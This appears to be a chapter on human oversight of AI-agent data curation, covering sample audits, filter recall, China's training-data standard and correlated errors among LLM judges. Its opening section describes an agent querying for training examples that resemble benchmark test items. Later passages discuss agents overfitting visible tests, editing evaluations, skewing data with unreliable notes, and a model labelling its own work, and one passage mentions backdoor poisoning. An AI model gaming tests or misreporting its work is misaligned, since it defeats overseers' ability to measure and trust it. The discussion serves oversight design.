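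The audit compares only text, so it would miss a test picture that appears with a reworded question. It also would not catch an agent that looks for examples that are merely similar to the test. After one round, the self-research agent wrote down its next question, "which coco samples resemble OCRBench/MathVista test items?" (COCO is the source of everyday photographs, and the other two are benchmarks.) The agent did something else in its next round. Asking the question broke no rule, and one of the strategy lists the researchers gave to other agents suggested choosing examples that match the benchmarks.

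Adding maths examples because a model is weak at maths is ordinary practice. But if an agent picks examples because they resemble particular test questions, the test becomes useless as a measure of maths ability. A program can't easily tell which reason the agent had, but a person can read the agent's notes and consider which it was.

The risk is greater when an agent writes or rewrites data. In an extension of the experiment, the agent had to read 5 to 15 of the model's wrong answers on each benchmark, along with the questions and correct answers, and have another model rewrite training examples to fix these failures. The instructions forbade copying or paraphrasing test questions. The best result was 34.7 after 20 rounds. Nothing in the study suggests that the agent cheated, but such an instruction is a weak safeguard when the agent can see the answers. The researchers list overfitting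 to visible tests as a common failure and recommend hidden ones.

### What the average leaves out

An average score can rise while performance on an important benchmark gets worse. In the last round of the unguided session, the agent kept a recipe that raised the average from 33.70 to 33.74 but lowered the MMMU score from 34.1 to 30.0, below its level before any fine-tuning. Even with the best recipe, which averaged 34.9, the model did worse than the base model on MMStar, a test of image understanding (32.1 against 33.8), and no better on MathVista. About a third of that recipe's gain over the random baseline came from one benchmark, MMBench.

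Other losses do not affect any benchmark. The table compares the whole pool with the set the unguided agent built in its sixth round, which scored 33.63.

| Source | Examples in the pool | Share of the pool | Examples chosen | Share of the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (everyday photographs) | 364,100 | 54.7% | 2,500 | 25.0% |
| Visual Genome (objects in pictures) | 86,417 | 13.0% | 1,875 | 18.8% |
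| OCR-VQA (book covers) | 80,000 | 12.0% | 1,875 | 18.8% |
| GQA (short questions about scenes) | 72,140 | 10.8% | 1,875 | 18.8% |
| Conversations without pictures | 40,688 | 6.1% | 0 | 0.0% |
| TextVQA (text in pictures) | 21,953 | 3.3% | 1,875 | 18.8% |

The agent removed every conversation without a picture. It had briefly tried adding 500 of them back, and the score fell. All eight benchmarks test how the model handles images, so none directly measures whether it can still hold a text-only conversation. Dropping these conversations may be sensible for a product that only reads labels in photographs, but it could be a serious mistake for a general assistant. A person who knows the product would immediately notice the zero in the table.

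The same applies to dialects, where a recipe can have the same bias as an ordinary quality filter, and to private information, licences and planted documents. If the agent's score does not measure a property, the agent is not rewarded for preserving it and may sacrifice it to gain a few hundredths of a point.

### Reading a recipe

An AutoData recipe is only a few dozen lines of code, so a person can read all of it. The one that Meng and colleagues found by searching with CORE works as follows. It fills half the budget, about 7.2 million documents, entirely at random. Then it draws another 14.4 million documents as candidates, gives each candidate $i$ a score, and keeps the better half. The score is

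$$\text{score}_i = a_i + p_{b(i)} + g_i,$$

where $a_i$ depends on the document itself, $p_{b(i)}$ on its position in the corpus and $g_i$ is a random number.

A reviewer would probably approve the random half quickly, because it guarantees that every kind of document keeps at least half its usual share. The random number $g_i$ has a similar effect, because it gives documents with middling scores a chance of being selected.

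She should look more closely at $a_i$. It averages four measurements and is higher for documents that are fairly long, use varied phrases, have a typical number of characters per token, and are easy for a small Qwen model to predict. Selecting for predictability could remove fluent writing in a dialect that was rare in the Qwen model's training data. She can ask for a sample of documents rejected mainly because they were hard to predict, and for the share of each topic and dialect before and after selection.

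The rule that most needs questioning is $p_{b(i)}$. The recipe divides the corpus, in storage order, into about 3,800 stretches of about 146,000 documents each. It gives each candidate a bonus or penalty based on the average quality of the candidates in its stretch. Both $a_i$ and $p_{b(i)}$ are on a standardised scale, so a document's neighbours count about as much as its own text. According to a comment in the code, this "rewards consistently clean source ranges".

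That explanation assumes that documents from the same source are stored next to one another. If they are, the rule is a hidden preference for some websites over others, and nobody has seen a list of the favoured websites. If NVIDIA shuffled the documents, the stretches differ only by chance, and standardising turns these tiny differences into large bonuses and penalties. Either way, where a document is stored could determine whether it enters the training set.

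The effect would be sizable. If scores are roughly normal, a candidate in a stretch two standard deviations below average has about a one in eight chance of selection, compared with one in two for a typical candidate. Even with the random half included, such a stretch ends up with little more than 60% of its proportional share.

The reviewer can settle the question by having someone shuffle the corpus, rerun the recipe and compare the scores over several runs, which takes less than an hour of computing on the small model. If the score does not change, she deletes the rule. If it falls, she finds out which sources the favoured stretches contain and decides whether to prefer those sources explicitly. An automated search has no incentive to do this, because its reward is the same whether a rule works for a good reason or a bad one.

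People can also review recipes when they should not read the data itself. In *LLM-AutoDP*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built an agent that prepares medical question-and-answer data so that staff need not look at sensitive records. Its recipes are short sequences drawn from four kinds of operation (cleaning, rewriting, generating and selecting), which allow 64 orderings plus the option to leave the data alone. A doctor can read such a sequence without seeing a patient's details, and would want to know about any step in which a language model rewrites medical answers, because a smoother answer can contain a new mistake.

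Huang and colleagues' results do not show whether the rewriting was safe. The abstract reports that models trained on the processed data beat those trained on unprocessed data more than 80% of the time, but on one large dataset the rate was 61% to 66% with GPT-4 as the judge and 54% to 59% with a Chinese medical model. The judges' preferences are no substitute for having a clinician, ideally one who already has permission to see the records, check a sample.

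### Who labels the record

CURATION-BENCH saves every recipe, dataset list, score and note, so an auditor can follow what the agent did. But few people will read hundreds of rounds, and Claude Opus 4.7, which also ran the main agent, wrote the labels that summarise them, so it judged whether its own rounds were justified or shallow. A model may well accept the kind of reasoning it would produce itself, and any such bias would make Claude's sessions look better than Codex's. The researchers call the labels diagnostic and publish the criteria, but they do not report how often a person agreed with the labels.

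In the final refinement of the winning recipe, the agent removed examples with badly predicted answers and cited a paper about training models on better image captions. Both concern the quality of responses, but the paper's approach is very different from the agent's calculation. This round still counted as grounded in evidence, as did every other round in these sessions. A person might have concluded that the agent had a good idea first and then looked for a paper to support it.

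AutoData similarly used Opus 4.7 to sort 600 recipes by type, including 200 that Opus 4.7 had written. This is less worrying because the categories describe visible features of the code, such as whether it adds or multiplies its measurements. For CURATION-BENCH, a person could label all 30 rounds of one agent's three sessions in a day or so, without first seeing the model's labels, and then compare the two sets. If they often disagree, the model's other labels are not very reliable.

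### The person's part

Suppose the imaginary team wants an agent to choose 50,000 examples for its chatbot. Most of the human work comes before the agent starts. The data lead decides what the chatbot is for and picks tests that represent it, including tests of skills the agent might otherwise sacrifice, such as ordinary conversation and handling dialects. She sets a minimum for each test as well as a target for the average, so that the agent cannot raise the average by 0.04 points while letting one test fall by four. She also has the team train models on ten random sets of 50,000 examples to measure how much scores vary by chance, and she asks for a gain clearly larger than that variation.

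The evaluation code and test answers should be on a machine that the agent cannot write to, and preferably cannot read from. An agent that could edit the test could raise its score without improving the data. CURATION-BENCH prevents this by having agents submit a dataset by command and get scores back. Someone other than the agent should also check the finished dataset, including its pictures, for test questions, using a limit much lower than 10%.

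One test has to stay hidden until the search is over. For a chatbot, it could be a few hundred new questions written by people who talk to the company's customers. The team retrains with the winning recipe using new seeds, trains another model on a new random set of the same size, and gives both the hidden test. If the data lead dislikes the result and has the agent try again, that test has become part of the search, and she needs a new one for the next winner. Replacing good hidden tests is expensive, so developers will be tempted to reuse them.

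The data lead then reads the winning recipe and asks what each rule is supposed to do, as the reviewer of the AutoData recipe did. She compares the pool with the chosen set by source, topic, length and language, looking first for any category that is missing from the chosen set. The agent's notes help explain a strange rule, but she should treat them as claims to check. An agent could also skew the data deliberately, and its notes would then be especially unreliable.

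Finally, she accepts or rejects the dataset. She may send back a recipe with a good score because she cannot explain why one of its rules works, if the team agreed beforehand that this is a sufficient reason. In AutoData, using a random sample instead of the winning recipe would have worsened bits per byte by at most 0.2%, and at the largest size it would not have worsened the result at all.

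## How many items people need to read

A data lead can make some decisions about a dataset after reading very little of it. In *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) audited five public collections of multilingual text that developers had built with automatic crawling and language detection. Two, OSCAR and mC4, contain ordinary web text. The other three contain parallel text, which is sentences paired with their translations, used to train translation systems.

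The team recruited 51 volunteers who between them knew about 70 languages, and took a random sample of 100 lines from each of 205 language sections (fewer if the section was shorter). The volunteers marked each line as usable, in the wrong language, not language or, in parallel text, wrongly translated. They read about 21,000 of some 18 billion lines. In 87 of the 205 sections, fewer than half the lines were usable, and in 15 none were. Much of the text labeled Hawaiian in mC4 was Twi, a language of Ghana.

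Overall averages had helped hide these faults. Kreutzer and colleagues found that 72% of lines in mC4 were usable when they weighted every audited language equally, and 93% when they weighted the languages by size. Someone who read 100 lines drawn from all of mC4 would have found it in good condition, because about 63 of them would have come from its eight largest languages. A developer who cares about Hawaiian has to sample the Hawaiian section, so the number of lines people need to read grows with the number of groups that matter.

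A native speaker needed less than two minutes to check 100 well-formed English sentences, while a volunteer working in a language they did not know needed up to two hours with dictionaries and web searches. In one of the parallel collections, volunteers who did not know the language agreed with proficient speakers 79% of the time on whether a line was usable. That is enough agreement to identify a badly corrupted section, but not to judge dialect.

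### What a small sample can prove

Suppose a share $p$ of the items in a pool is bad and a person reads $n$ items drawn at random. The share of bad items in the sample will vary around $p$ with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

This formula does not include the size of the pool. As long as the sample is a small part of the pool, 400 pages give as accurate an estimate for 553 million documents as for one million.

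When a sample contains at least ten or so good items and ten or so bad ones, the true share of good items lies within about two standard errors of the observed share 95% of the time. If 50 of 100 lines sampled from a section are usable, that range is 40% to 60%. Kreutzer and colleagues therefore could not rank sections of middle quality, but they could easily tell the very bad ones from the good ones.

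When a sample contains fewer bad items, the range becomes lopsided and needs an exact calculation. The imaginary team estimated that 1% of its pages contained private information, based on finding it in four pages out of 400. The 95% range for that estimate is about 0.3% to 2.5%, or 3,000 to 25,000 pages.

A reader who finds no bad items in a sample of $n$ can be 95% confident that the share of bad items overall is below about $3/n$. This is called the *rule of three*. It holds because the chance of a clean sample is $(1-p)^n$, where $p$ is the share of bad items, and this chance falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. The Dutch team found no missed personal data in its sample of 100 documents, so at 95% confidence, up to about 3% of its documents could still have contained some.

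### Later audits

Researchers still use the method. *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn* (2026) has a native speaker apply the same error labels to corpora of Lombard, a minority language of northern Italy. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) describes a European project whose members read 200 documents in each of 22 languages, 50 from each of four groups of web crawls. In most languages, up to 3% of documents were in the wrong language, but in Asturian the share was 31%. Splitting the sample by crawl group showed that the newer Common Crawl material had about half as much unnatural text as the other three groups, which a single pooled sample would not have revealed.

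*HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes the project's next release, for which speakers of 23 languages read 348 documents each on average. An estimated 66% to 75% of the Bosnian section was in another language, mostly Serbian. These ranges account only for chance in which documents were sampled. Of two people who read the Czech sample, one marked 34% of the text as unnatural and the other 1%, and the published range of 24% to 30% contains neither figure. Reading more documents would narrow such a range but would not settle what "unnatural" means.

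Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026), in *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, had a language model with tools look for systematic faults in the 26.5 million Slovak documents in FineWeb2, a corpus that uses one data recipe for more than a thousand languages. The model could count anything in the corpus's metadata without limit, but could open only 300 documents in each run. It wrote a rule to pick out each fault, and a native speaker then labelled a sample of the documents each rule selected, without knowing which rule had selected them. In a random control group, 8% of documents were bad.

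The largest fault was a machine-generated content farm on free web hosts. The rule for catching it selects 1,408,437 documents, or 5.32% of the Slovak corpus. The speaker read 19 of them and judged 14 to be bad, so the true rate could be between 51% and 88%. The rule could therefore be catching between 720,000 and 1.24 million bad documents. A machine can count exactly how many documents a rule selects, but the estimate of how many are bad is only as precise as the human sample allows.

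Random reading would have found this farm too, since 300 random documents would include about 16 from it. The same model proposed an almost identical rule when the researchers gave it 300 random documents and no tools. Another fault, Czech text labelled as Slovak, affected only 0.12% of documents, so a random sample of 300 has about a 30% chance of including at least one. A directed search can find such rare faults, but it cannot estimate the total number of faults, because nobody knows what it missed. Šuppa and colleagues therefore claim to have measured precision but not recall.

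### China's sampling standard

China has written the sample audit into a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. It is aimed mainly at services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and it supports their registration with the government. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and state institutes were among the drafters. The "T" marks a recommended standard, and according to the introduction to the English translation, it is unclear how far anyone can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so hard.

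The standard contains four numerical checks on training data.

| Check | Items checked | Condition for passing |
|---|---|---|
| Each source, before and after collection | A random sample of unspecified size | At most 5% contain illegal or "unhealthy" material |
| Human reading | At least 4,000 from each type of data, such as text or images | At least 96% contain no listed risk |
| Keywords and classifiers | At least 10% of each type of data | At least 98% contain no listed risk |
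| Personal information | At least 4,000 from all the training data | Every item is free of it or has consent or another legal basis |

The numbers for the human and machine samples are the same as those the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, set the year before in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). That document required one sample from the whole training corpus, rather than one for each type of data, so a developer of a model for text and images now has to read 8,000 items instead of 4,000. The sampling figures have also moved to an appendix marked "for reference". They have more weight in a companion standard, GB/T 45652, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), whose main text includes 4,000 items at 96% and 10%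 at 98%, again drawn from all the training data together.

An item fails if it contains any of 31 listed risks. The 2024 document defines failure this way for all samples, while the 2025 one states this definition only for a model's answers. The first group of risks covers political speech, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, separatism and content that harms the national image, as well as terrorism, obscenity and "false and harmful information". The list then covers nine kinds of discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and violations of individuals' rights, such as their privacy. The last two risks, inaccurate and unreliable content, concern sensitive services such as medical advice. Only the first 29 risks count toward the 5% limit on sources.

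The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University translated a 2024 draft of the companion standard. CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* notes that "safety" in that draft includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. A developer elsewhere can reject the list and still learn from the sampling rule, which works the same way for any definition of a bad item.

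### What 4,000 items can detect

Factories have long used this kind of rule, called *acceptance sampling*. An inspector draws a fixed number of items from a batch and accepts the whole batch if no more than a set number are defective. Here the sample is 4,000 items and the limit is 160. The binomial distribution gives the chance that a corpus passes.

| True share of bad items | Chance of passing |
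|---|---|
| 3% | Over 99.9% |
| 3.5% | 96% |
| 4% | 52% |
| 4.5% | 7% |
| 5% | 0.2% |

Reading 4,000 items makes this test reliable. If providers read only 400 and kept the same 96% threshold, the test would reject about a tenth of corpora with 3% bad items and accept about a fifth of those with 5%. At a minute each, 4,000 items take one person about 67 hours to read, which any company that trains a large model can afford.

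But the test can only be as strict as its threshold. If 3% of the documents in a corpus the size of ClimbMix (553 million documents) were bad, the corpus would contain 16.6 million bad documents and would almost certainly still pass. Reading 40,000 items instead of 4,000 would not change this, because the threshold is how much bad material the authorities will tolerate, and reading more items only shows more precisely whether a corpus exceeds it.

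A single pass rate also gives every failure the same weight. A page that insults people from one region counts the same as a page that explains how to commit an attack, so a corpus could pass even if all its failures were of the worst kind. The pass rate also ignores the length of items. The Slovak content farm made up 5.32% of the documents but 12.3% of the words, because its pages were more than twice as long as the average. A language model trains on words, so a data lead should ask for the share of words as well as the share of documents.

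The machine check covers 10% of the data, or 55 million documents for a corpus the size of ClimbMix. Sampling error is very small at that size, so almost all of the remaining error comes from the keywords and classifiers. If a developer filters its data with a classifier and then checks it with the same one, the data will pass at 100% no matter how many bad items the classifier missed. Those items can be found only by having people read a sample of the data.

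The 5% limit on each source addresses the problem hidden by the mC4 averages. Without it, a developer could add a source in which a fifth of the items are bad, and if that source made up 1% of the corpus, the overall share of bad items would rise by only 0.2 percentage points. However, the standard counts a single domain name as a source and doesn't set a sample size for each source. The Slovak part of FineWeb2 alone comes from 351,844 hosts. Reading ten documents from each would take one person about 29 working years, so providers will have to leave most of these checks to software.

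The check for personal information allows no failures, which makes it far stricter than the others. After the imaginary team ran its privacy filter, about one page in 973 still contained private information. A sample of 4,000 pages would contain none less than 2% of the time. To have an even chance of passing, the team would have to reduce the rate to about one page in 5,800, or show that it had a legal basis for the private information that remained. The companion standard has a similar zero-tolerance test. An inspector draws at least 1,000 items after preprocessing, and each must either be free of illegal material or have a record showing that it was kept out of training. A corpus with 3% bad items would have essentially no chance of passing this test, but would easily pass the 4,000-item test that the same standard applies later.

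None of these checks counts good material that the filters removed. A provider could delete every page that mentions Taiwan and do better on all of them. The standard does address this problem in finished models, by requiring a set of questions that a model should answer and allowing it to refuse at most 5% of them. A similar rule for data would have people read a sample of what the filters removed.

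People check labels more closely than raw text. For labels that teach a model to be safe, at least one reviewer has to approve every item, which is possible because a set of safety labels is tiny compared with a corpus. For other labels, people sample each batch, and illegal content in a sample voids the whole batch. A separate standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), covers labeling.

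### When the sample is clean

Suppose a corpus does far better than the standard requires, and the readers find no bad items among the 4,000. By the rule of three, up to 0.075% of the corpus could still be bad. In a corpus of 553 million documents, that is about 415,000 bad documents.

For 415,000 mildly offensive forum posts, a developer may reasonably decide to go ahead. Planted documents are another matter, since about 250 were enough to install a backdoor in the poisoning experiments. If an attacker hid 250 documents among 553 million, the chance that a sample of 4,000 would contain any of them is

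$$1-\left(1-\frac{250}{553{,}000{,}000}\right)^{4000} \approx 0.18\%.$$

To have a 95% chance of drawing at least one poisoned document, the team would have to read about 6.6 million documents, which would take some 55 working years at a minute each. The companion Chinese standard recommends testing for poisoned data, but only as an optional item in the assessment.

Corpus size matters here, unlike when a team estimates a share, because a sample of a given size is less likely to include any of the same 250 documents if the corpus is larger.

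### Estimating a filter's recall

To measure directly how well a filter works, people have to read both the items it flags and the items it doesn't. Counting bad items in the finished data is not enough. Suppose the imaginary team runs a new filter for abusive text on a pool of 1,000,000 items, and it flags 20,000. The team reads 500 of the flagged items, chosen at random, and finds that 400 are bad. It also reads 2,000 of the 980,000 unflagged items and finds four bad ones.

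The flagged side has a precision of 80%, so the filter caught about 16,000 bad items. On the other side, 4 in 2,000 is 0.2%, which scales up to about 1,960 missed items. If $F$ and $U$ are the numbers of flagged and unflagged items, and $a$ and $b$ the bad shares in the two samples, then

$$\text{recall} \approx \frac{F\,a}{F\,a+U\,b} = \frac{16{,}000}{16{,}000+1{,}960} \approx 89\%.$$

Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the four bad items that readers found among the 2,000 unflagged items they read. With so few found, the true rate of bad items among unflagged items could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.5%, so the filter could have missed as few as 530 bad items or as many as 5,000. Recall is therefore between 76% and 97%. If the readers had overlooked one of the four, the recall estimate would have been 92%.

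Reading more flagged items would narrow this range only slightly, so the team should spend its time on unflagged items, even though the work is dull. If it read 8,000 unflagged items and found 16 bad ones, the range would narrow to between about 83% and 93%, but the reading would take another 100 hours. Teams are tempted to read flagged items instead, because four out of five turn out to be bad, which confirms that the filter is working.

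Developers can use the same arithmetic to measure how much good text a filter removes. Kreutzer and colleagues tried to rescue the worst parallel sections with a stronger language detector. In Lingala, the share of correct lines rose from 8% to 80%, but the detector also threw out half of the correct lines, and only about 3,000 of 22,000 lines remained. Across the bad sections, recall, the share of good lines kept, fell by 77.5%. A developer who looked only at the cleaned text would have seen the improvement but not this loss.

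### Correcting a model's labels

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small human sample to correct a total that comes from a language model's labels. An LLM judge labels $N$ items, giving each item $x$ a label $f(x)$ of 1 if it seems bad and 0 if not. People then read a random $n$ of the items and give each a label $y$. The estimated share of bad items is

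$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x_i) \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(y_j - f(x_j)\big).$$

The first term is the judge's own answer, and the second is the average amount by which the judge is wrong.

Suppose the judge labels all of the imaginary team's million items and flags 3.0% of them as bad. People then read a random sample of 2,000 and find 12 bad items that the judge had passed and four harmless ones that it had flagged. The judge therefore undercounted the bad items in the sample by eight, or 0.4 percentage points, so the corrected estimate for the full set is 3.4%.

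The judge's labels make this estimate more precise than the human sample alone. The 2,000 human labels include 68 bad items, which also gives 3.4%, but with a range of 2.6% to 4.2%. With the judge, the range is 3.0% to 3.8%. The team would need to read more than 8,000 items to get a range this narrow without the judge. The judge improves precision because it and the people disagreed on only 16 items, so the correction varies much less from sample to sample than the count of bad items does.

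The judge needs to label only a random sample of the pool. Šuppa and colleagues measured a cost of $3.42 per thousand documents when a model read the first 400 characters of each. At that price, labelling all million items would cost about $3,400. Labelling a random 100,000 would cost about $340 and give almost the same range, because nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the human sample.

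A poor judge can make the estimate worse. As a rough guide, a judge helps only if it disagrees with people less often than bad items occur. Disagreeing on 0.8% of items is fine when 3.4% are bad, but if only 0.2% were bad, the judge's mistakes would add more noise than its labels removed. A later version of the method handles this by multiplying the judge's label by a weight $\lambda$ in both terms and choosing the $\lambda$ that gives the narrowest range. Setting $\lambda=0$ gives the ordinary estimate from the human sample, so a bad judge only wastes the resources used to run it.

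The correction assumes the human labels are correct, so any mistakes the readers make carry over into the result. It also corrects only the average. The team now knows that about 34,000 items are bad, but the judge flagged 30,000, some of them harmless, and the team can't tell which bad items the judge missed. If the judge is too harsh on Scots and too lenient on everything else, the errors could cancel out and make the average correction zero. The team would find this out only by making a separate correction for Scots with its own human sample.

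Providers who follow the Chinese standard already have much of what the method needs, since people label at least 4,000 items and software labels at least 10% of the data. The standard treats these as two separate requirements. If the provider also ran the software on the items people had read, it could estimate the true failure rate more precisely and learn how often the software is wrong, with almost no extra work.

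### Choosing a sample size

The necessary reading depends mostly on the question. The hours below again assume one minute per item.

| Question about a pool or group | Random items to read | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Is most of it usable? | 100 | Under 2 |
| Is the bad share nearer 3% or 5%? | 4,000 | 67 |
| Is the bad share below 0.1%? | 3,000, all of them clean | 50 |
| Is the bad share below one in a million? | 3 million, all of them clean | 50,000 |

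By auditing a sample, a team can estimate with modest effort how often a common fault occurs in a pool and whether the rate is above an agreed limit. If the team samples both the items a filter keeps and the items it removes, it can also estimate how much the filter misses. These results apply only to the pool the sample came from and to faults a reader can see in a single item.

Sampling cannot show that a pool contains no abuse images or planted text, so protection against them still depends on matching and source approval.

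An audit also goes out of date when the developer adds a new crawl or changes a filter. The Slovak project's rules are a partial remedy because they can run again on the next version of the corpus. All seven rules together took 0.7 seconds on 26.5 million documents, using metadata from earlier processing. But such rules find only the kinds of fault that somebody has already described, so someone still needs to read a new random sample from each version.

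## Which items are sent to a person

A sample audit can show that about 34,000 of a million pages are bad, but not which ones. To correct individual pages, a team has to decide which items a person will read. In *routing*, software decides most items and passes the rest to a reviewer. Reviewers should get the items on which they can prevent the most harm.

### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose the software's decision on an item has a probability $m$ of being wrong, and a reviewer's decision on the same item has a probability $h$. A wrong decision costs $C$, and a review costs $c$. If nobody reviews the item, the expected cost is $mC$. If the reviewer decides, it is $hC + c$. The review is therefore worthwhile when

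$$C\,(m-h) > c, \qquad\text{or}\qquad m > h + \frac{c}{C}.$$

If an error costs $20, a review costs $0.50 (a minute of someone's time at $30 an hour) and the reviewer errs 1% of the time, the threshold is 1% plus 0.50/20, or 3.5%. The team should review every item on which the software's error risk is higher than that. If an error would cost $2,000, the threshold drops to just over 1%. It never drops below 1%, however high the stakes, because the reviewer would make more mistakes than the software on items with a lower risk. For those items the team needs a more accurate reviewer, such as a specialist.

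The two kinds of mistake rarely cost the same. The imaginary team might estimate that training on a page of private information costs $20 and losing a harmless page costs one cent. A $0.50 review costs more than the harmless page it might rescue, so the team has good reason not to read rejects one at a time. But this calculation treats each page separately, and a filter that discards half of a community's writing does more damage than the sum of those one-cent losses. The team has to sample the rejects to find that kind of loss.

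The rule assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the software's, which is untrue if reviewers tend to accept whatever the software suggests. It also assumes that the team knows each item's error risk. Teams don't know this risk, so they rely on signals that should rise with it.

### Confidence, unfamiliarity and topic

The simplest signal is the model's own confidence. An LLM judge can attach a probability to each decision, and the team can review everything below 96.5%. This works if the judge is *calibrated*, meaning, for example, that it is right on about 90% of the items for which it reports 90% confidence. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) describes Trust or Escalate, a 2025 framework that uses one model's confidence to decide when to call in a person and comes with mathematical guarantees. Such guarantees usually depend on new items resembling those the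 team used to set the cut-off.

Kohli also cites evidence that LLM judges are poorly calibrated on items that human annotators disagree on, where a person's judgement probably matters most. Suppose a judge assigns 99% confidence to a group of items but gets only 90% of them right. The team would review none of them, although their 10% error risk is nearly three times the threshold. The team could find the problem by having people label a sample, and then move the cut-off.

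A program can also compare each new item with earlier ones and send reviewers those that look different, since a trained filter is more likely to be wrong about kinds of text that were not in its training data. But the program can only compare features such as vocabulary, so it may miss a planted page that imitates ordinary ones. Bad material can also be common, like the content farm that made up 5% of the Slovak corpus. Much unusual text, such as dialect or poetry, is good, so reviewers may spend most of their time approving it.

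Teams can also route by topic, sending people anything about medicine, children or weapons. Unlike the other signals, topic indicates how serious an error would be rather than how likely it is. Software still has to detect the topic, and a medical page that it misses is routed like any ordinary page.

### Disagreement between models

A team can also have several models judge each item and send a person the items on which the models disagree. This needs no human labels in advance, but it misses errors when all the models make the same mistake.

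Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often that happens on multiple-choice questions. They used answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and from 71 models to 14,042 questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. On average, the two matched 60% of the time on Helm and 42% on the Hugging Face leaderboard, compared with the 33% and 13% expected if models chose at random among the wrong answers.

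Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

Comparing the models with random choice overstates how alike they are, because some wrong answers are much more plausible than others and two unrelated models could easily choose the same one. This does not affect routing, since an item is not sent to a reviewer when both models give the same wrong answer, whatever the reason.

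Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for another distortion. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. Their measure of similarity is

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that the two models give the same answer and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the probability for two independent models of the same accuracy. A value of 0 means no more agreement than independence would produce. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy, and harder questions did not explain much of the rise.

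They also had nine judge models mark 39 models' free-text answers to difficult questions, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, with an average correlation of 0.84 between mark and similarity. Models similar to a good judge are often good themselves, which explains part of this link, but the link remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) also found that judges from all four model families tested favoured answers from their own family. A team that has one model write data and a related model check it should therefore expect the checker to approve some of the writer's mistakes.

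Both 2025 studies used models that are now old, and Goel and colleagues caution that they had to measure similarity with multiple-choice questions and did not establish causation. In September 2026, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found a similar pattern in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, which tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better answer in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

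The effect on routing follows from a short calculation. If two judges each err on a share $p$ of yes-or-no items, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, both are wrong with probability

$$p^2 + \rho\,p\,(1-p).$$

The table applies this to 10,000 items, with each judge wrong on 8% of them.

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| Items on which the judges disagree | 1,472 | 648 |
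| Items that both get wrong | 64 | 476 |
| Error rate among items on which they agree | 0.75% | 5.1% |

If the judges' errors are independent, the team can skip the items on which they agree, since 0.75% is well below the 3.5% threshold. At the measured correlation, those items are above the threshold and the team should read them all. The correlation also produces fewer disagreements, so the data would look cleaner even though the judges share more than seven times as many mistakes.

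Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key, where good judges would all give the correct answer and be marked wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that random mistakes in the key barely changed the correlation among a set of weaker judges, but mistakes that every strong model avoids are not random. The true correlation for strong judges could therefore be lower than 0.56, though probably not low enough to treat them as independent.

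Adding judges helps less than one would expect. If $n$ judges have an average error correlation $\bar\rho$, they carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,\bar\rho}$$

independent judges. Ten open-weight judges in the same study had an average correlation of 0.21 and so counted as about 3.5. Asking one model repeatedly is worse still. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) used juries made of copies of one small Qwen model, and accuracy rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five. Buying from several companies did not help Hossain and colleagues much either, since the errors of strong judges from different providers were about as correlated as those of Google's Gemini models with one another.

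In Kohli's study, nine models from seven families labelled 1,000 sentence pairs, deciding whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The models all gave the same label on 319 pairs, and that label was correct on 290 of them (90.9%). A team that reviewed every disagreement would have to read the other 681 pairs.

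A team that sent every disputed pair to a person would have reviewed 681 of the 1,000 pairs and still missed 29 unanimous mistakes. The majority was wrong on about 37% of the disputed pairs and 9% of the unanimous ones, so disagreement is a reasonable way to decide what to read first, but it can't show that the remaining items are correct. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, so error rates on routine data should be lower.

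A lower trigger could use more judges and send an item to a person when any one of them dissents. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time, and a majority vote of 15 models did worse than the best model alone. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, so this rule would have caught most errors. It would also send a person every item that only the weakest judge gets wrong.

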